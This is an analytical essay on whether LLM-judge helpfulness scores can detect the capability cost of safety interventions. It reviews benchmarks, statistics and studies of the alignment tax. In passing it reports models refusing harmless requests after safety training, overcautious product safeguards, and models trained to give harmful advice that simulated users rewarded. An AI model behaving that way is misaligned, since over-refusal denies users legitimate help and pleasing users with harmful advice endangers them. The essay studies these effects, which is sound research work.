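# Can LLM-judge scores detect the capability cost of a safety intervention?

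## Safety interventions, capability cost and judge scores

A safety intervention is any change that developers make to a large language model (LLM), or to the system around it, to make it safer. Such changes sometimes make the model less useful. To check for this, developers often have a second LLM, the LLM judge, rate how helpful the model's answers are before and after the change. This method is fast and cheap, and it works on open-ended requests that have no single right answer, but it is much less clear whether it can detect a small loss of usefulness.

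Safety interventions act on different parts of a model's training and use. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples or ratings of the behaviour developers want, such as refusing dangerous requests. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge, such as how to build a weapon. Activation steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a chosen direction to its internal activations while it runs. An output filter blocks or replaces answers that it classes as harmful before they reach the user. Developers can also filter the data before training or place a prompt in front of every conversation.

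### What an intervention can cost

Capability cost is the loss of useful ability that a safety intervention causes. Much of the literature calls it the alignment tax or safety tax, though these terms often cover more. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page, for example, includes extra developer time and computing power as well as lower performance. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separated performance taxes from the expense of aligning a model and from the delay before its release. Only the performance tax is a capability cost. Leike defines it separately for each capability. If the unaligned model performs at level Z on capability X and the aligned model performs below Z, there is a performance tax on X. A model can therefore get worse at translation but not at coding, and an average over many kinds of request may not show this. Leike also suggested measuring the tax as the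 extra computation the aligned model needs to get back to Z. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one to reach Z, the tax is 100%.

Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the tax from a mild intervention, a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. It compared models of several sizes with and without the prompt. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by an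 amount that did not depend much on model size. The format of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did, so the choice of format could easily have hidden a drop that small.

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 by rewarding answers that a second model predicted people would prefer. The fine-tuned model scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining updates into the fine-tuning reversed most of these losses. The resulting model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on the other three tests.

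These results are too old for the size of the losses to be a guide to the models of 2026, but the direction of the scores is more informative. Human labelers clearly preferred the fine-tuned models, including the version without the repair, to GPT-3, even though that version's benchmark scores had dropped. Preferences alone would therefore have shown only an improvement.

The term is still in use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a section on the safety tax. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses a two-turn logic puzzle to illustrate the alignment tax, showing a case where training on human preferences impairs a model's handling of longer dialogues.

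The capability cost may also be zero or negative. Leike notes that alignment fine-tuning sometimes raises benchmark scores, and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size. This is unsurprising, because a pretrained model only continues text, and training it to follow instructions makes its existing abilities easier to use. But comparing tuned and untuned models makes safety training look better than it is, because the tuned model has been taught both to be helpful and to avoid harm. A fairer baseline is a model with the same helpfulness training and no safety training.

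### Three losses in one score

Suppose an intervention lowers a model's true mean helpfulness rating from 8.5 to 8.4 on a ten-point scale. The true mean is the average rating the judge would give over an unlimited number of similar requests. How much a drop this small matters to users depends on which answers got worse.

A drop of a tenth of a point in the average judge score could have very different causes. If the model now refuses some harmless requests, and the judge rates each refusal 1 where the old answer earned 8.5, one refusal in 75 requests would produce the whole drop. If the judge takes off four points when a previously correct answer becomes wrong, one such answer in 40 would have the same effect. So would a one-point loss on every tenth answer because it is less complete or has too many warnings. These penalties are invented for illustration. A software company might never notice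 the clumsier style but would care a great deal about one wrong answer in 40.

All of these losses have occurred in practice. The regressions in reading and translation were losses of correct answers. Leike cites the cautious safeguards on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 at launch as an example of losing legitimate uses. InstructGPT also had a problem of style. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility.

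Judge prompts usually combine several qualities into one score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ask the judge to consider an answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then to output one number. They list combining these qualities among the limitations of their study.

### How a judge scores an answer

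An LLM judge is usually an ordinary language model with a special prompt. In the simplest format, the prompt contains the user's request, one answer, and an instruction to explain briefly and then give a rating, often from 1 to 10. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues published doesn't define the difference between an 8 and a 9. They warn that such ratings may miss subtle differences between two models and are likely to shift more than comparisons between answers when the judge model changes.

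In the second format, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. This makes small differences easier to see, but the order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdicts matched only 65% of the time. They suggest asking twice, with the order swapped, and counting contradictory verdicts as a tie.

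A judge with a rubric checks an answer against a list of criteria, and the score is the number of criteria met or a weighted sum of them. *FairJudge* (2026) names Prometheus among the judges that use explicit rubrics. A rubric with separate criteria for correctness, refusal and completeness can distinguish these qualities, which an overall rating combines. However, a rubric does not by itself identify the correct answer. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on a small set of maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with their default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Current judges are far better at mathematics than GPT-4 was in 2023, but the models whose answers they rate have also improved.

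### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

MT-Bench, introduced by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories that include writing, roleplay, maths and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 rates each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the mean of the 160 ratings. In the original results, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model without fine-tuning, scored 2.61. A fall from 8.5 to 8.4 is tiny compared with that spread. It is a loss of 16 points from a total of 1,360, which could come from sixteen one-point deductions or about two refusals.

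In AlpacaEval, the model under test and a baseline model both answer a fixed set of 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model exactly as good as the baseline should score 50%.

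Length distorts this number badly. Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model itself to be concise, or to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a regression in which the chance of winning depends on three things:

chance of winning = logistic(model effect + length effect + instruction effect)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Setting the length effect to zero and recomputing the win rate estimates how the model would have fared had its answers been as long as the baseline's. The range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The benchmark is still current. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes both the raw and the length-controlled win rate on the same default set of 805 prompts.

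The length correction can make judge scores more or less accurate when they are used to evaluate a safety intervention. Refusals tend to be short and hedged answers long, so an intervention can easily change the length of answers along with their quality. The correction may remove undeserved credit for padding, but it may also restore some of the credit an answer should lose when it is shorter because it leaves out something useful. Dubois and colleagues guard against the extreme case, a model that deliberately cuts off its weak answers, by placing a mild penalty on the length effect when they fit the regression.

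### Scores, errors and detectable losses

Every measured score is partly luck. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on the evaluation of AI, draws on a classical equation from the theory of testing:

observed score = true score + error

The error in a mean judge score comes from the choice of questions, random variation in the model's answers, and inconsistency in the judge. The measured mean might rise from 8.46 to 8.49 after the intervention even though the true mean fell from 8.5 to 8.4.

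Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. It depends on which models are being compared. A test that spreads models from 2.61 to 8.99 can have very high reliability because the real differences are large, yet still fail to distinguish a model at 8.5 from one at 8.4. Test-retest reliability is narrower and measures how closely scores agree when the judge rates the same answers again.

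A score is valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. A judge that consistently favors a confident tone has the same fault, and repeating the ratings will not expose it. For MT-Bench's first results, Zheng and colleagues trained three versions of Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, on increasing amounts of conversation. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, rose by almost ten points, from 37.3 to 44.1 to 47.1, but the judge's scores barely changed, at 5.95, 6.04 and 6.00. Human raters can also miss differences in capability. Contractors who compared models for Askell and colleagues rated the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models about equally. The researchers did not believe the two models were equally capable, and blamed the raters'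 training and incentives.

An item is one test prompt or question. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured mean and the true mean, and it shrinks as the number of items grows. Power is the probability that a statistical test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. If it is 0.3 points on a benchmark, the test will usually find no significant change whether the intervention lowered the true mean score by 0.1 points or not at all. A paired comparison, which compares the scores of the two versions on each item, lowers the minimum detectable effect because a question that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other.

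### Three views of judge scores

Some people think judge scores are good enough because they track what people prefer and cover the open-ended requests that make up much of real use. Others would rely on tests whose answers can be marked right or wrong without a judge's opinion, because a wrong answer is wrong however well it reads. A third group keeps the judge but has humans label a sample of the same answers, then uses those labels to estimate and remove the judge's errors.

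The disagreement over whether judge scores can detect a capability loss is largely about facts. If a judge's ratings of the same answers vary by more than the loss, a single round of judging cannot settle much. A model that averages 8.5 already earns many 9s and 10s, and ratings near the top of the scale carry little information about further differences. This is a ceiling effect, and the same problem at the bottom of the scale is a floor effect. The comparison also depends on measurement invariance, which means that answers of equal quality get equal expected scores whichever model wrote them. A judge's severity, or how far it scores above or below a reference rater on average, does not distort the comparison if it is the same for both versions of a model. A judge can be half a point too generous to both, but if it is a tenth of a point more generous to the new version's style, it completely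 hides a fall from 8.5 to 8.4. Even a judge with none of these faults is limited by the number of items. The most direct evidence comes from trials that measured the same intervention with both a judge and checkable tests.

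## The case that judge scores are good enough

Much of what people ask a chatbot, such as drafting a difficult letter or explaining a diagnosis, has no single right answer. A safety intervention harms these users if it makes the answers worse. A judge rates those answers directly, while a multiple-choice exam measures something further from what the users need. Zheng and colleagues made this argument when they introduced MT-Bench. They compared LLaMA-13B, which only continues text, with Alpaca-13B, the same model after instruction training. The two are very different as assistants, but their MMLU scores were close, at 47.0 and 48.1. GPT-4's ratings separated them more clearly, at 2.61 and 4.53.

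Comparing a model before and after an intervention requires only the difference in judge scores, so people who rely on these scores don't have to claim that an 8.5 means anything in itself. They can also argue that a loss too small to move the judge's average is probably too small for users to notice. This second argument is weaker, because an average can hide a rare but serious loss.

### Agreement with people

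The classic evidence is a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human picked the same answer 85% of the time, while two humans did so 81% of the time. With ties included, the first-turn figures were 66% and 63%. When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

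GPT-4 is long out of date, and current judges may well do better, but the choice of comparisons matters more than the age of the judge. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, and agreement depended heavily on how much the two models in a pair differed in quality. It was close to 100% for the most unequal pairs and about 70% for the closest, where chance would give 50%. The versions of a model before and after a mild intervention are likely to differ even less.

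Leaving out ties also removes many close calls. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's ratings of single answers into preferences and compared them with human votes. Of 1,280 first-turn comparisons, 541 were excluded because GPT-4's ratings or the human vote was a tie. Agreement was 85% on the rest but 60% on the full set. Many of the effects of a mild intervention would probably show up in comparisons like the 541 that were excluded.

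A newer study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), tested a judge's ratings directly. The researchers trained 11 models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice, such as encouragement to start smoking. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rated how harmful the answers were. The three researchers then rated 150 answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had rated them. They compared each researcher's ratings with the mean of the other two's, and did the same for the judge.

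Eshuijs and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.786 for the judge and 0.807 for the human baseline. The judge ranked the answers about as well as the researchers did (rank correlation 0.831 versus 0.822), but in two of the three settings it rated answers as less harmful, on average, than they did. They therefore trust the judge to track relative changes during training, but not to measure the absolute level of harm.

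This is good support for using a judge to measure change, but the judge rated harm, not helpfulness. Harm had a fairly specific meaning here, such as how much an answer encouraged the user's bad habit, whereas a helpfulness score combines several qualities. The 150 answers also covered a wide range of judge scores, which makes it easier to agree on their order. The same study used a second, smaller judge to predict each user's satisfaction, which is closer to a helpfulness score. Eshuijs and colleagues checked that judge only against another language model. Agreement was low, which they say is probably because the task is subjective.

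### Averaging over many ratings

A benchmark score is the mean of many ratings, so it can be reliable even if single ratings are not. Suppose each rating has an independent random error, typically of two points. The mean of 160 ratings then has a typical error of 2/√160, or about 0.16 points, and four times as many ratings would halve that.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares judge ratings with human ones. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated 2,500 answers from 25 models on five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of the same answers. For single answers, the correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, meaning caution and refusal. For each model's average, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.78, and was 0.62 for responsiveness, the trait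 closest to helpfulness. These correlations are somewhat inflated because Contreras chose the 300 answers to cover the full range of judge scores. Still, agreement rose with averaging, as the argument predicts.

The limit of the argument is easy to see when the error has two parts:

mean judge score = true mean + shared bias + average random error

More ratings shrink the last term but don't change the shared bias. More judges help only with biases that the judges don't have in common. In Contreras's data, the judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. This shows that judges from three companies can share a tendency that is much weaker in people, though it doesn't prove that the judges overrate long answers, because verbosity is not quality.

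Contreras also had the models describe themselves in a questionnaire, with more tentative results. On responsiveness, these self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings, and controlling for length and formatting did not remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. With 25 models and a p-value of 0.042 on one trait out of five, this could be chance. Contreras suspects that models and judges have learned the same idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. If so, an intervention that moves a model's tone towards that ideal could raise its score even as the content of its answers gets worse, and averaging more scores would not reveal the decline.

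The 25 models also came from 17 developers and differed a great deal. A correlation across such a varied group is weak evidence that the same judges could tell apart two versions of one model.

### Losses outside multiple-choice tests

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, mostly by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Compression raises the same question as a safety intervention does, whether the changed model is as good as the original. Across seven tests with checkable answers, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original. But with most methods, many individual answers, up to 13.6%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips.

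Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel out because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often. In a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the model originally got 600 of 1,000 questions right, it would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If it chose at random among the three other options, about 18 of those 53 would become right. The net loss would be 12 questions, and in practice somewhat fewer, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

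GPT-4's ratings on MT-Bench seemed to show a decline that accuracy had not. The original Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Dutta and colleagues also read the answers of an 8-bit and a 4-bit version themselves. The 4-bit version ignored instructions more often, made more mistakes and rambled. When asked to include only books published after 1980, it listed some from 1954.

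The judge scores are weaker evidence than they look. Two compressed versions of Llama-2-13B scored about 0.3 points higher than the original, and Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's judging. But noise of that size could also explain nearly all the drops they report for Yi-34B, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.33. The six drops for Llama-2-70B are larger, but they share the same baseline, so if the original model's score was too high by chance, it would exaggerate them all.

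Dutta and colleagues also thought the judge understated the damage. They described the 8-bit and 4-bit versions as significantly worse despite losing "only" 0.4 points, though they conceded that this was subjective. Some of the failures they found can be detected without a judge. For example, a program can check a publication date.

Accuracy can also reveal more than their comparison suggests. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) found a 0.79% drop in accuracy highly significant using McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. The test detects no change when the two numbers are equal, however large they are. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that 145 of 1,707 evaluations of compressed models had the same accuracy as the original. In the median case of these, 7.2% of the answers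 had flipped. In the most extreme case, a model lost 34 of 198 answers and gained 34 others.

It's doubtful that balanced flips are a capability cost. The model answers differently but is no less accurate on that test, and Dutta and colleagues call flips only a warning that behaviour has changed. Multiple-choice tests can miss a decline in writing or in following instructions, but a noisy drop in MT-Bench scores does not show how large any such decline is.

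### Established practice

Judge scores are also a convention, which makes papers easier to compare. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses them in a typical way. Its intervention fine-tunes a model on harmful text and ordinary conversations. The training pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text away from those of the original model, so that a harmful answer breaks down as the model writes it. To preserve capability, it also penalizes any departure from the original activations on ordinary conversations. Averaged across a range of attacks, Mistral-7B's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

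To show that the models were still capable, Zou and colleagues reported MT-Bench scores and the Open LLM average, which covers six tests with checkable answers, including HellaSwag. They measured refusals separately, on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Model | MT-Bench | Open LLM average | HellaSwag | WildChat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
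| Mistral-7B, original | 7.60 | 65.4 | 84.8 | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 7.53 | 65.4 | 82.6 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 8.05 | 68.8 | 78.6 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 8.00 | 68.3 | 76.8 | 6.2% |

From the first two columns, Zou and colleagues concluded that performance fell by less than 1%, and the largest relative drop is indeed 0.9%, in Mistral's MT-Bench score. But summed over 160 ratings, the two MT-Bench drops come to only about 11 and 8 points, which one or two refusals could cause. They are also much smaller than the gains that Dutta and colleagues dismissed as noise on the same benchmark. Scores this close are consistent with no loss and with a loss several times larger than the one measured.

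The other two columns are less reassuring. HellaSwag scores fell by about two points in both models. In Mistral, this drop was hidden in the average by gains on other tests, including 1.2 points on the maths test GSM8K. Refusals also rose, although part of the rise may come from how Zou and colleagues counted them. For the original models they searched for typical refusal phrases, and for the models with circuit breakers they also measured how improbable the text was.

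Taken at face value, the refusal figures mean that Llama-3 refused four more requests in every hundred. If it had done so on MT-Bench, and the judge had rated each refusal 1, its score would have fallen by about 0.28. The score fell by 0.05, so Llama-3 probably refused few additional questions among the 80 in MT-Bench. Even a perfect judge can only rate answers to the questions in the benchmark.

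Zou and colleagues used both the judge and the other kind of test, as Zheng and colleagues had recommended, and published the results that complicate their conclusion. MT-Bench also showed a large difference, with R2D2, a version of Mistral trained against one particular attack, scoring only 6.00.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) checked their judge, Llama-3.1-70B, against experts before using it to compare several ways of aligning a smaller model. Experts labelled 1,920 answers as better than, worse than or equivalent to a reference answer, and the judge agreed with them 81.0% of the time. The researchers took this as support for using the judge at scale to rank the methods on factuality, safety and other qualities. But agreement was 98.4% on safety, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness, so the judge was most reliable on the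 quality that safety interventions aim to improve and less reliable on two that they might damage.

Researchers also infer from small differences on measures other than judge scores that there was no real loss. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, describe their methods as improving safety while maintaining overall utility. In one comparison, Llama-2-7B's average rate of harmful answers was 7.6% after fine-tuning on worked reasoning about safety and 39.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Average utility was 44.1% and 45.3% respectively. Whether to call that "maintained" depends on how large a loss the tests could have detected and how large a loss would matter.

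### Agreement and small losses

Even excellent agreement about which answer is better does not show that a judge would detect a small change in the average score. In the earlier example, where one correct answer in 40 becomes wrong, the average would fall by 0.1 if the judge penalized these errors, but would stay the same if it missed them because the answers were still fluent and confident.

Both judges could easily pass an agreement study. If errors of this kind decide one in 40 human-labelled comparisons, missing all of them would lower a judge's agreement by at most 2.5 percentage points. A judge that would otherwise agree with people 85% of the time would still agree at least 82.5% of the time, which is more than the 81% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found between two humans. Conversely, a judge with mediocre agreement could detect the loss if its mistakes were random, affected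 both versions equally and averaged out over enough questions.

A direct test would give the judge answers from models with a known difference in ability and check whether its average score changes by a suitable amount. Zheng and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Vicuna-7B comes close to such a test, and GPT-4 rated the three almost the same.

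## The case for tests with checkable answers

MMLU clearly separated the three versions of Vicuna-7B, as people who prefer checkable tests would expect. A multiple-choice answer gets the same mark every time, however confident or friendly it sounds. Marking is also easy enough for a test to have thousands of questions, and with enough of them a paired comparison can detect a drop of 0.3 points. Judge-scored benchmarks are usually much smaller and noisier. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that the median improvement claimed on such benchmarks, 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 5, was below the noise level of every benchmark in the study. On this view, developers should measure the loss of capability on tasks with right answers and use judge scores as a supplement at most.

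### Large losses in reasoning models

The best-known evidence that safety interventions can reduce capability comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three of them: s1.1-32B, LIMO32B and a DeepSeek model they call DeepSeek32B. All three were built on Qwen-32B-instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Reasoning training had made them better at maths and science but also more willing to answer harmful questions.

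Huang and colleagues used two safety datasets, each with 1,000 harmful requests and safe responses to them. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, the chain of thought is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the chain of thought is long and discusses the particular request. They then tested the models on AIME24 (competition maths), GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level) and MATH500 (more maths problems). They also gave the models 1,000 harmful requests and had a moderation model count the harmful answers. The results for s1.1-32B, in percent, were:

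| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Average accuracy was originally 63.4%. It fell by 7.09 percentage points (11% of the original) with SafeChain and by 30.91 points (49%) with DirectRefusal. Huang and colleagues write the point losses with a percent sign. DirectRefusal left the model less accurate than Qwen-32B-instruct, so the model lost more accuracy than it had gained from reasoning training.

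Huang and colleagues report only GPQA scores for the other two models. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek32B's score by 15.16 points and LIMO32B's by 14.64. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by just 1.01 points, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so the text was familiar. LIMO32B lost 8.08 points with SafeChain and became no safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

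The smaller losses rest on very few questions. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the ten-point drop with SafeChain is three problems, and those three account for nearly half of the 7.09-point average loss. DeepSeek32B's 1.01-point loss is two of GPQA's 198 questions. The losses from DirectRefusal are much too large to be chance, but losses that large are little evidence that the same tests could detect a small one. They also don't show that a judge would have missed these losses, because Huang and colleagues did not have a judge rate helpfulness. A judge would probably notice that a model had lost nearly half of its correct answers on MATH500.

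Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between a refusal, an unfinished answer and a mistake in algebra. One sentence of thought is enough in each of DirectRefusal's thousand examples, and the model may have carried this habit of brief reasoning over to maths. If so, some of the ability may remain, though users would still lose the benefit of it. Huang and colleagues also caution that they used only supervised fine-tuning, and that safety training by reinforcement learning might have different effects.

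### Attempts to reduce the cost

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own. They had the smaller s1.1-7B rephrase the safety examples, removed the failed attempts, and trained it on the rest. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered the model's average accuracy on four tests from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rephrased data lowered it to 48.7%. The average safety score was 99.5% with the original data and 96.3% with the rephrased data. On two other safety datasets, rephrasing raised average accuracy from 40.7% to 44.1% and from 21.1% to 42.3%. Across the three datasets, accuracy after training on rephrased data was still 9 to 16 points lower than before safety training.

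On MMLU-Pro, one of the four tests, part of the measured loss may be a failure to finish or format an answer rather than a loss of knowledge. The test has up to ten options per question, so guessing should score at least 10%, yet the model scored 4.3% after training on one of the original datasets. It probably often gave no usable answer. Xie and colleagues limited the chain of thought and answer together to 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which may have cut some answers off. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7%, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 57.4%.

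Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning and trained on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step, they compute one direction in which to change the model's weights for safety, *s*, and another for reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product *s·r* is negative, they correct the safety direction:

corrected *s* = *s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r*

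This removes the part of *s* that points against *r*. A small enough step in the corrected direction barely changes performance on the reasoning tasks. Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer needless refusals, with no loss of general reasoning, in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical argument applies only to abilities that the reasoning data represent, so the quality of a letter, for example, could still fall.

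The safety tax has been defined as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if performance rises. This definition is sensible for true performance but misleading for measured scores, because it counts random drops and ignores random gains. If the intervention had no effect and the measured change had normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the measured tax would still average about 0.4 points.

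The better such methods work, the smaller the loss that a test has to find.

### Knowledge fell while judge scores rose

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues compared judge scores directly with results on checkable tests. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 items. By their list of test sizes, about 22,550 items measure world knowledge (including maths and reasoning), 740 measure instruction following and 129,090 measure safety. The judge scores came from Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a baseline model.

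In the most relevant experiment, Feuer and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3-8B before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The three versions had already been trained to follow instructions, each on a different dataset.

| Instruction data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
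| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

All three models lost knowledge while the judge's scores rose, more than doubling in two cases. Someone who looked only at Arena-Hard would have missed this loss, much as someone who looked only at human preferences would have missed InstructGPT's losses. The judge wasn't necessarily wrong, since the answers may have become clearer and more thorough, but its scores were not evidence that the models had kept their knowledge.

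The same table shows that a test with checkable answers also needs many items to detect small changes. The margin of error for knowledge was about 0.5 points, so the two drops of 1.8 points are clear. For instruction following, which had 740 items, the margin was about 3.5 points, and none of the changes can be distinguished from chance.

Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, two collections made up mainly of checkable tests, correlated at 0.94 with each other but at only 0.51 and 0.40 with Arena-Hard. They conclude in the abstract that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures, which is too strong. With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the votes of human users, also correlated at only 0.65 and 0.68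 with the two collections. Some of the gap therefore comes from a difference between what people prefer and what the tests measure, rather than from error by the judge.

### Style and correctness

To find out what influences judges' overall verdicts, Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. Across models, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

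This doesn't prove that style caused the verdicts, because a model that writes well is often also more accurate. Feuer and colleagues looked for common factors behind 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments and found that correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on a single factor. The judge may be failing to separate style from correctness rather than ranking style higher. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites other work in which judges confused qualities such as fluency and relevance. If the judge doesn't separate style from correctness, asking it for a separate correctness score helps less than it seems to.

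In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of their best-scoring model's answers, which lowered its score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and compressing them lowered it by 63%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because in their published example the error is a single line in a long plan for a chatbot, advising that data be formatted inconsistently, while the sarcasm runs through the whole text. Many users would also prefer the answer with the error to the sarcastic one.

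The 13% penalty applies when every answer contains a planted error. If only one answer in 40 contained an error, the expected drop would be about 0.3% of the score, while Arena-Hard's margins of error can reach 4%. The judge penalizes errors, but far too little for rare ones to show up in the average score.

### Results with newer judges

Feuer and colleagues used judges from 2024 or earlier. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one test, each pair of answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. Four of the five models strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%. When one answer was cut short, all five models chose the complete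 one in at least 88% of cases. So these judges can detect a large omission, but most of them also favor formatting much more than the annotators did.

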